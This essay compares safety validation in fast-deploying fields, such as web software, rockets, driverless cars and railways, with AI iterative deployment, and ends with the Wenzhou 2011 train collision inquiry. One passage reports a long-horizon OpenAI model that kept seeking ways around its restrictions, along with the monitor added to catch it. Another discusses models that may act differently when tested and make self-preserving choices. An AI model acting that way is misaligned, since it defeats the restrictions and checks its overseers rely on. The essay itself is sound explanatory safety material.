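# Safety Validation in Fast-Deploying Engineering Organisations and What It Teaches About AI Releases

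## What it means to deploy fast, and what safety work it changes

Safety validation means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for its real use. It goes beyond checking that the system meets its written specification, because a specification can omit a situation that later hurts someone. Every engineering organisation does some validation, but organisations differ in how much of it they finish before the public depends on the product, and how much they expect to learn from operation.

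Airliner makers do most of their safety work before a new aircraft type enters service. Before the type can carry passengers, its maker has to show a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, that the design meets a long list of requirements. The wing must bear one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. Everyone on a full aircraft must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits out of use. Airlines and makers still learn a great deal once the aircraft is in service, and regulators order repairs for faults that turn up then.

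A team that runs a web shop can rely on brief testing before release and close monitoring afterwards. If it rewrites the payment page, for example, it can run automatic tests for an hour, show the new page to one visitor in a hundred and watch the share of payments that fail. If that share rises, an engineer restores the old page within minutes, and the shop loses a few sales. Two years of testing would cost far more than the failures it prevented, and would probably still miss a failure that occurs only with an unusual combination of browser and bank.

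An organisation has a deploy-fast culture when it habitually releases products before completing all proof of safety, then improves them using what it learns in operation. This is common in web companies, but builders of railways, rockets, driverless cars and AI models have also adopted parts of it, and their failures can do much more harm than a lost sale.

### Terms for the life of a product

A company might sell electric bicycles whose braking software it can update over the internet. Its engineers validate each new version before release. A regulator or careful managers may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for adults riding in a flat city would not cover a mountain descent. The company may then choose a staged release, in which it gives the new version to a small share of users first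 and widens access if nothing goes wrong.

Once people are riding, the company can learn from incidents and near misses. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit, such as a brake locking and throwing the rider. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the same brake locking on an empty street while the rider stays upright. Near misses let a company learn about a fault without anyone being hurt, but only if it hears about them, and a rider who stayed upright may never report the problem.

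If the engineers trace the fault to the new software, their quickest response is a rollback, which replaces the faulty version with the previous one. A rollback works only if the previous version still runs and was itself safe. A fault that was there from the start needs a different response, often a recall, which is a formal duty or decision to repair, withdraw or replace a faulty product already in use. The repair that a recall prescribes is called the remedy. A cracked brake lever needs a new lever, but software may need only another update, so a recall doesn't always mean returning the product to a shop. The last step is the postmortem, a written account of the failure, its causes and the changes that follow.

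An organisation that requires proof of safety before use puts most of its safety effort into validation and the safety case. One that deploys fast does much of its safety work later in the product's life, through staging, monitoring, rollback and postmortems. If those are weak, it is releasing early without adequate safety work.

### The argument for iterative deployment

AI companies call the practice iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of AI models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so that developers and society can learn from each before the next. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has argued for it at length.

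OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. A gradual transition, it said, gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. It also argued that releasing weaker versions early would leave fewer situations in which there is only one chance to get things right.

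The other part of the argument is that laboratory tests only show developers how a system behaves in situations the testers thought of, and users bring others. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives the fullest version. The company used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it argued that in such a world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This argument depends heavily on progress being gradual, because if a model leaps well past its predecessor, lessons from the predecessor may not help much in making it safe.

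OpenAI's best evidence for the second part is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes a model that could work on a single problem for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that assesses the whole session instead of one action at a time, then restored limited access. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity.

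Learning from use succeeded here, but OpenAI evaluated its own fix on a small sample. The deployment was also internal, so the episode is better evidence for trying a model with a few people under close watch than for releasing it to the public.

### From GPT-2 to the current wording

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that produces text by predicting the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full version and publishing a much smaller one because it feared people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

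In May 2019 OpenAI named the procedure "staged release", published a version with 345 million parameters, and gave larger versions to partners in AI and security research. MIT Technology Review put the February version at 8 per cent of the full size and the May version at roughly a quarter. OpenAI released a version about half the full size in August. In November it published the whole model to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, although other groups had already released bigger models. In OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explained that the intervals between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

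Software companies usually stage a release by giving one version to more and more users. OpenAI's "staged release" instead gave everyone larger and larger versions, which limited how capable the public model was at each stage but not how many people had it.

The current wording comes from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". He added that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy, since it also has to make safe systems. He called the old worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. A year earlier, the company had instead described its handling of GPT-2 as the kind of outsized caution that goes with expecting a sudden jump.

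Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, objected to that earlier account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his view that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. The 2019 documents support this view, since OpenAI wrote in May of that year that it wanted people to evaluate the effects after each stage. Brundage worried more that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

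### Who sets the pace

The argument for iterative deployment justifies releasing systems only as fast as developers can learn from the previous release. The main objection is that commercial pressure sets the pace instead. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, left in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, told Nolan that the approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, made a narrower point that is harder to answer. He said that iteration works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and that some of OpenAI's new systems may differ a lot from anything it has released before.

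OpenAI's own rules are more informative than testimony from former employees and campaigners, which can't settle the matter. As early as May 2019, OpenAI defended releasing the 345-million-parameter model partly by arguing that many others could already train something similar. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause has a reasonable basis, since withholding a model protects people less once they can get an equivalent elsewhere. But it also lets a competitor's timetable influence the decision, whether or not anyone has finished learning from the previous model.

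Altman's reply is that safety has to come before business. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that the company should hold back its strongest models, or stop work on them, until it can argue persuasively that they are safe. The company has withdrawn or held back some releases. It has also moved part of the way towards the airliner maker's order of work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from February 2025, had already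 urged developers to borrow from aviation and nuclear power and to do their risk work before the final training run, giving lower cost as one reason to start early.

Anthropic has slowed down too. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had delayed training the next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei acknowledged that he had earlier called for 60 days.

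So companies do sometimes slow down. But a wait of 14 days, when its author once wanted 60, looks more like a compromise than a measure of how long learning takes. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by the laboratories and for government measures that "shift incentives", so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. That request would make little sense if learning already determined the industry's pace. The objection leaves open whether learning from deployment works, but it shows that a company's use of the phrase is no evidence that the learning takes place.

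### Four conditions

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error as a route to safety. People learn from it only under favourable conditions, and the argument for iterative deployment depends on four of them.

1. People notice failures soon. The web shop sees failed payments within minutes.
2. The organisation can limit exposure. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during restricted internal use, before the company widened access.
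3. The organisation can undo the release. OpenAI cannot do this with GPT-2, because anyone may have kept a copy of the published model.
4. Fixes carry over to the next version. A corrected braking routine stays correct when the bicycle maker redesigns the display, provided that nobody rewrites the routine.

These conditions are this reference's own test, which no company has adopted, and the later sections apply it to every case. The conditions also depend on one another. If a company starts with 1 per cent of its users and doubles the share every day, the release reaches everybody within a week. A fault that takes two weeks to appear will have reached everybody before anyone can detect it, so the staging will have protected no one.

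OpenAI has doubted the fourth condition most openly. In the same 2025 statement that made the case for learning from each system in turn, it cautioned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The third condition also needs care, because a rollback does not undo harm already done. It restores the old braking software but does not heal the rider's broken wrist. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman told Politico that society should accept some negative consequences in exchange for AI's benefits and for wide public access to it. Whether that trade is fair depends a good deal on who suffers the consequences, which the four conditions do not address.

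### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of record can test all four conditions, so the cases below are grouped by type of evidence. An official inquiry explains one failure in depth. Investigators of a train collision, for example, can spend months examining the equipment, questioning the managers and working out why each safeguard failed. But they can't say how often such failures happen, because they took up the case only after the collision and didn't examine the thousands of uneventful journeys.

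Fleet data let a regulator compare the crash rates of different fleets. If a fleet of cars drives ten million kilometres and has 20 crashes, its rate is two per million kilometres. But a database entry that holds only a date, a place and a description of the damage will seldom explain why the car did not brake.

Other records fall in between. Flight-test records are detailed but cover few flights. Recall filings describe only recognised faults and their remedies. Software companies can randomly choose which users get a new version, which isolates the effect of a single change if that effect appears quickly and in something the company measures. Surveys collect what engineers say about their own teams. AI companies' incident reports can be as detailed as an inquiry, but the company that had the failure usually decides what goes into them.

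## How much can be learned from operation: the theory of trial and error

The case for learning from operation is older than the AI companies. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky argued that trial and error usually makes societies safer than trying to foresee every harm. He called efforts to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage "anticipation", and the capacity to learn from errors and recover in better shape "resilience". The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes the two approaches that open his book, "trial and error, and trial without error". Under trial without error, nobody may try anything new until they can guarantee it will do no harm.

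Wildavsky thought that such guarantees are rarely possible and that waiting for them is also dangerous. If a hospital refuses a new heart monitor until its maker can prove it faultless, some patients die of heart attacks that the old monitor misses. Forecasters also guess wrong, so a society that spends heavily on predicted dangers guards against many that never occur and has less left for those nobody predicted. In earlier work, he had argued that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people have less practice in handling it.

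Wildavsky did agree that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, and he had described the circumstances ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978). He and Weiner observed that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened, which works as long as people can cope with the results. But they wrote that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover".

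Applying this exception requires someone to predict whether a society would survive an error, and Wildavsky distrusted prediction. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated 1 April, denied that the accident refuted his view that taking no risks is the highest risk of all. He wrote that mistakes and accidents suggest that risk is part of life. They do, but people still have to decide whether to learn from the worst possible reactor accident or prevent it, almost whatever that takes. Much of the disagreement about AI is also about how bad the worst outcome could be. People who expect nothing worse than fraud and bad advice can rely on trial and error, but those who expect an irreversible catastrophe are invoking Wildavsky's exception.

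### What a clean record proves

How much a given number of trials can teach is a question for statistics, and when failures are rare the answer is discouraging.

Suppose a web shop's new payment page has handled n payments without a failure. Let p be the chance that any one payment fails, and assume that each payment succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that all n succeed is then (1 − p)^n. A page with a high failure rate could have had a lucky run, but the higher the rate, the less likely the luck. Statisticians commonly disregard luck that would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the clean run is the p that solves

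(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a shop that has processed 3,000 payments without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 will fail. The bound is 3 divided by the number of payments. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but this record isn't enough to establish that. If one payment had failed, the 3 would rise to about 4.7, and the shop would need about 4,700 payments to make the same claim.

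Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars for RAND, an American research institute. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without killing anyone (3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. One death during that distance would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

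Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If a fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, researchers would need about 11 billion miles for a good chance of confirming it, or roughly 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Lesser harms are easier to measure because they happen more often. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million failure-free miles, or two months, and for reported crashes it takes 1.6 million. So a company learns about frequent, mostly minor failures much faster than about rare, fatal ones. As the cars become safer, measuring their safety takes even more miles.

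The waiting times depend on the size of the fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. But it drove those miles while carrying the public, so the evidence that might have justified its release came from the release itself. Kalra and Paddock doubted that any method could fully establish the cars' safety before public use. They recommended limited pilot studies, and regulation in which regulators gather new evidence, review it on a schedule and change the safety requirements accordingly. Their approach is close to Wildavsky's position, but adds a limit on exposure. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, asked how policymakers should weigh smaller risks in the short term against larger gains later.

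An average rate can also hide who bears the risk. Phil Koopman (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that people care about things such as whether risk is transferred from one group to another. A fleet could match the human death rate while killing fewer drunk drivers and more pedestrians, which few pedestrians would accept.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

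Road deaths are frequent compared with the failures that concern aircraft designers. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes as its main example the requirement that a critical aircraft system have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even a fleet of a thousand aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

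They asked what an observer with no other information should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. On their calculation, the chance that it survives a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have even odds of running another billion hours without failing, it would first have to run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would reduce that to 114 years.

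An engineer who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that earlier trust. The engineer can conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours only by having believed roughly that before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini went through the usual grounds for such trust and found each weaker than it seems. Separate teams can write separate versions of a program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program, and the description may leave out something that matters in the real world. They concluded that even with the best methods, engineers who achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been used a very great deal.

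One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to provide separate safety mechanisms as well. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a monitor that works independently of the model, so that a harmful action gets through only if both fail.

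Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, but judged their basic message from 1993 still valid. With enough simulated hours, the main doubt is whether the test itself is sound, and especially the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. AI companies have the same problem when they use one model to grade another's answers, because even a million graded answers won't reveal a kind of harm that the grader overlooks. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability engineers can demonstrate. They said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

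### What changes when engineers fix the faults

The calculations so far assume that nobody changes the product. An organisation with a deploy-fast culture changes it after every failure and expects the next failure to take longer to occur. Engineers call this improvement reliability growth.

The most widely used model of it goes back to James Duane, an engineer at General Electric. In the 1960s he noticed that when he plotted the cumulative failures of a machine against its operating time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell near a straight line. Larry Crow, who worked for the US Army, later gave the pattern a statistical form. The expected number of failures up to time t is

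N(t) = λt^β.

Here λ sets the overall scale and β describes the learning. If β is 1, the failure rate stays constant and the repairs achieve nothing. If β is below 1, failures become rarer, and if it is above 1, they become more frequent. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1), which JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a manual for statistical software, calls the failure intensity. For products used in separate missions or launches, *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* counts those instead of hours, so engineers can apply the model to a rocket such as SpaceX's Starship.

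A rocket with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has N(t) = √t, so it will have had 10 failures by flight 100 and 20 by flight 400. Its failure rate is 0.5/√t, which falls from 1 in 20 at flight 100 to 1 in 40 at flight 400. Halving the rate took four times as many flights and ten more failures. At the same pace, the rocket would reach a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at flight 250,000, after 500 failures. That many failures would be easily tolerable for a web shop if each were one lost order, but not for any airline.

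Real software can improve about this slowly. Littlewood and Strigini gave test data for a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Those figures correspond to a β of about 0.48. Improvement slows because engineers find and remove the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults seldom appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

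### Which assumptions a new model breaks

The growth curve holds only if engineers keep improving the same system, people keep using it in the same way, and the fixes work. Even in ordinary software, a fix may not work, because it can introduce a new fault as large as the old one or larger. Littlewood and Strigini cited evidence that some large systems, after a long history of fixes, reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

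A newly trained AI model most clearly breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. Correcting the bicycle's braking software leaves the other routines unchanged, but training adjusts numbers throughout a model, and developers generally can't locate an earlier correction afterwards. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* describes the reliability growth model as tracking progress within a single test phase. A new AI model is closer to a new machine, so its developer can't simply add the predecessor's billion safe conversations to its record. The assumption holds much better when a company leaves the model unchanged and only adds a filter or a monitor.

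How people use the product also changes, though more gradually. They give a more capable model harder tasks and more access to their files and accounts, and attackers look for new ways around its safeguards. Developers can partly test whether fixes work by replaying the situations in which the old model failed, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, but a model can learn to handle the replayed cases and still fail on variants. Developers keep their tests, monitors and procedures from one model to the next, so the organisation retains much of the growth even where the product starts again.

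However, an organisation's record is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. With no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a company that has released ten models without a disaster would have a 1 in 12 chance of a disaster with the eleventh. That is probably too pessimistic, because developers know more about a model than how its predecessors fared. But the formula also leaves out a reason for pessimism, which is that the eleventh model may differ in kind from the first ten.

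The same article contains reliability theory's closest equivalent to the argument for iterative deployment. Designers could make a series of small improvements and leave each in operation long enough to build up a convincing statistical record. In principle, this could make a product of ordinary reliability extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini recommended the practice where it is feasible, but warned that strengthening one part of a machine can shift the strain to a part that was never designed to bear it, and that complex software is even less predictable. A company that releases large improvements in quick succession also fails to meet the scheme's conditions, because it requires small changes and long periods of operation between them.

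### A staged release in numbers

Suppose an AI company expects a billion conversations a day and first gives its new model to 1 per cent of users for a week. The model then has 10 million conversations a day, or 70 million over the week. The table shows what to expect from faults of different frequencies, assuming every conversation has the same small chance of triggering a given fault.

| Frequency of the fault | Expected cases in the week | Chance of at least one case in the week | Expected cases per day after full release |
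|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 700 | Almost certain | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 7 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.7 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.07 | 7% | 1 |

The most common of these faults appears about 100 times a day, so the company will probably find it even if it detects only one case in a hundred. The rarest will most likely stay hidden until the full release, and then appear about once a day. That hardly matters if the fault produces a rude reply, but even one occurrence may be too many if it gives someone real help with a weapon.

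If a model is released to 1 per cent of users for a week and no failures occur in 70 million conversations, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 23 million. That could still mean up to 43 failures a day once everybody has the model. This daily limit depends only on the share of users and the length of the stage, so it would be the same for a company with a tenth of the traffic. To be 95 per cent confident of less than one failure a day after full release, either company would have to run the 1 per cent stage for 300 days, or give the model to 10 per cent of users for 30 days, without a failure.

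A short release stage will miss slow harms, however many people take part. If a model's bad advice takes a month to damage someone's health or finances, a one-week stage will contain no cases of that damage. The calculations also treat conversations as independent, but users talk to one another. Once somebody posts a trick online that defeats the safeguards, a failure that had occurred once in a billion conversations can become common overnight.

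### Forecasting what has not happened yet

An ordinary test puts a question to a model once and records whether the answer was harmful. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 will probably pass, and so will one that would refuse it a billion times in a row, so the test doesn't show how rare a harmful answer is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead measured each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when no answer in a test is harmful, some questions have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones hint at how high the probabilities would go in a much larger set of questions.

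The forecast works in four steps.

1. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. They fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top end.
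4. They extend the line. With 900 test questions it starts from shares of around 1 in 900, and a forecast for 90,000 questions reads off the score that only 1 question in 90,000 should exceed.

They tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the worst question among 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, 900 clean answers would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 300, so the method provides much more information from the same test.

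The new method's forecasts still missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, across all the test sizes tried. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure developers.

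Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller, more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each of 10,000 questions and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the keyword would appear in more than half of the answers to the worst question. The researchers also forecast power-seeking and self-preserving choices with some success, but only in multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when working on a task.

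They also found that total risk can be high even when no single question is dangerous. If each of 10 million questions has a 1-in-10-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent. A company that looked only for individual questions that reliably defeat its safeguards would miss this risk.

The largest deployment they simulated had 500,000 questions, a two-thousandth of one day's traffic in the staged release above. They thought the line could extend to billions of questions, but this is hard to check before release because it would take billions of test questions. They also drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, which again assumes that use does not change, though they acknowledged that attackers adapt and users find new applications. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would also break the assumption.

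Jones and colleagues suggested continuing the measurements after release, on real questions, and updating the forecast as use changes. A company that did this could get a warning before the first harmful answer, but only about kinds of behaviour it had already thought to measure.

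## The inquiry into China's 2011 high-speed train collision

Railway signalling engineers, like airliner makers, usually check a system thoroughly before it enters service instead of fixing it afterwards as a web shop might, because a wrong signal can kill hundreds of people before anyone can correct it. China's high-speed rail programme put great pressure on this practice in the 2000s. On the evening of 23 July 2011, one of its trains ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. Investigators appointed by the State Council, China's cabinet, found that the signalling had entered service before anyone had finished checking it.

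### A network built in seven years

China built the world's largest high-speed network in seven years, according to Knowledge at Wharton, an American business school's magazine. In 2004 the Ministry of Railways invited foreign makers to bid for train contracts, requiring them to assemble the trains with Chinese partners and hand over technology. By the end of June 2011 China had 9,676 km of high-speed line.

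In 2004, Tadaharu Ohashi, who then ran the Japanese train maker Kawasaki, advised that China would need eight years to master running trains at 200 km/h and another eight to reach 350 km/h, but a 350 km/h line opened at the end of 2009. Ohashi was not a neutral judge, since Kawasaki later threatened to sue if China misused its technology. But T. C. Kao, an engineer who helped build Taiwan's high-speed railway, also thought China had spent too little time on testing.

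Signalling suppliers were also in a hurry. *Independent Safety Assurance for Fast Developing Railways in China* (Zhang, 2010) describes suppliers who had to develop parts of the country's new train control system while installing it on real lines. Demand grew so fast that they hired engineers with little experience. Zhang, a manager at a safety assessment firm, considered the established engineers competent and safety-conscious, and recommended training and independent assessment, both of which the firm sold.

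The Ministry of Railways approved new equipment for the main lines. Beijing Review's *Design Flaws, Mismanagement Blamed for Train Crash* (2011) pointed out that the ministry both regulated and operated the railways. The people who wanted to open lines quickly therefore worked for the same organisation as the people who decided whether the signalling was ready.

### From the lightning strike to the collision

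Railways detect trains with track circuits. A small current runs through the rails of each section of track, and when a train enters, its wheels short the circuit and the equipment registers the section as occupied. At Wenzhou South station, an LKD2-T1 control system collected these readings and used them to set the signals for approaching trains. Such equipment is supposed to be fail-safe, meaning that any breakdown should stop the trains.

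Severe lightning struck the area between 19:27 and 19:34, according to Li, Tang and colleagues' *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, which reconstructs the accident from the official report, ministry documents and interviews with railway experts. The lightning blew a fuse in the LKD2-T1, which then kept using the last reading it had collected beforehand. The track was empty at the time of that reading, so the signal stayed green whatever was on the line.

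Staff could still have caught the fault. Railway Gazette reported that a station technician noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed the fourth, which falsely showed green. Maintenance workers overlooked an alarm about the failed circuit board and left the equipment in use.

Train D3115, with 1,072 passengers, was the first to approach the faulty section. China Real Time Report's *Wenzhou's Black Box* (2011) quotes the dispatcher, Zhang Hua, telling the train's driver to go by sight and stay below 20 km/h if he met red lights. In the section, trouble with the track circuit triggered the automatic protection system, which stopped the train. The driver needed more than seven minutes to override the system. He called the dispatcher six times and the station operator called him three times, but none of the calls connected.

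Zhang's screen showed the track as empty. He was working a 12-hour shift, and in the minutes after D3115 left he had dealt with eight other trains and checked on other stations. He assumed D3115 had got through and sent train D301, with 558 people aboard, after it. He did not tell D301's driver, Pan Yiheng, about the faulty section.

At about 20:29, D3115 started moving again. It entered the next section, where detection still worked, and reappeared on the screen. A dispatcher radioed Pan that there was a train ahead. Less than half a minute later, at 20:30:05, D301 hit D3115 at 99 km/h with its emergency brakes on. Six carriages derailed, and some fell from a viaduct. The crash killed 40 people, including Pan, and injured 172.

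The train's protection system had failed safely, but the trackside equipment had failed dangerously. Either failure alone would probably have done little harm. If D3115 had kept moving, it would have cleared the section before D301 arrived, and if the signal had turned red, D301 would have stopped.

Li and colleagues found that Zhang trusted the equipment to be fail-safe. Little on his screen suggested otherwise. In *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System*, Cai and Wu (2013) criticised the system for showing controllers, drivers and maintenance staff very little about what had gone wrong when it stopped collecting data. They were proposing their own warning system, but the events of that evening support their criticism.

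### How the equipment passed review

A research and design institute in Beijing, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Railway Signal and Communication Corporation (CRSC), designed the LKD2-T1. According to Han (2012), who summarised the official report for the railway trade press, the institute never set up a formal development team for it or tested it comprehensively.

Li and colleagues add that the project team based the LKD2-T1 on another unfinished product and did not fully analyse the hazards. The team reported its progress to the institute by word of mouth and lost some of the design documents. The institute's managers approved the new system on the basis of an oral report.

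Three other organisations could have stopped it. CRSC was responsible for combining all the signalling on the line but did not inspect its subsidiary's work. The Ministry of Railways carried out a technical review without adequate material and allowed the equipment into Wenzhou South before it had been tested enough. The Shanghai Railway Bureau, which ran that stretch of line, should have refused equipment that nobody had fully validated. There were several layers of checking on paper, but each organisation seems to have relied on another to do the work.

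Cai and Wu argued that testing the software's behaviour in abnormal conditions would have exposed the defect. A simple test could have been done in an afternoon: an engineer could have cut the power to the input circuits on a test bench, simulated a train on the track and checked whether the signal turned red. But someone would first have had to recognise a blown fuse as a hazard, and the purpose of a hazard analysis is to identify such hazards. Dong (2012), in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that no one had analysed the hazards systematically, either for the railway as a whole or for the design.

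Running trains was a much slower way to find the fault. According to Shanghai Daily's *Green light that signaled disaster for bullet trains*, the signalling had been in use since September 2009, about 22 months before the collision. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 22 months without a failure give only a 50% chance of another 22 without one. This fault could cause a crash only when a fuse blew, a train stopped in the affected section and another train followed it, so almost none of the trouble-free journeys could have revealed the problem.

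Li and colleagues list "fly-fix-fly" among the causes at both the ministry and the railway bureau. The phrase comes from early aviation and means operating a machine, repairing what breaks and operating it again. Wenzhou was not a fair test of a deploy-fast culture, which fly-fix-fly resembles, because the railway had given up much of its advance checking without making sure that anyone would notice an alarm.

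### What the railway told the public

The first official explanation was lightning. On 25 July, Zhengzhou Evening News' *动车追尾，祸首可能是雷击* ("Lightning may be to blame for train collision", 2011) reported the railway's preliminary view that a strike had disabled the equipment. It had, but signalling designers have to expect lightning. According to Railway Gazette, three days later the new head of the Shanghai Railway Bureau told the investigators that the signal had failed to turn from green to red, and the design institute apologised. The public therefore learned of the design flaw quickly, within five days of the collision.

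The treatment of the wreckage did more damage to public trust. Workers under the viaduct dug a large pit and pushed the front of a train and other broken parts into it. A railway employee told Zhengzhou Evening News that rescuers needed the space for heavy machinery, and that workers had also buried wreckage after a 2008 crash, once investigators had finished collecting evidence. Someone caught up in the accident replied that even after a minor scrape, drivers have to wait for the police before they move their cars. The newspaper reported that on the night of 25 July, investigators had the remaining carriages moved to a nearby station for examination.

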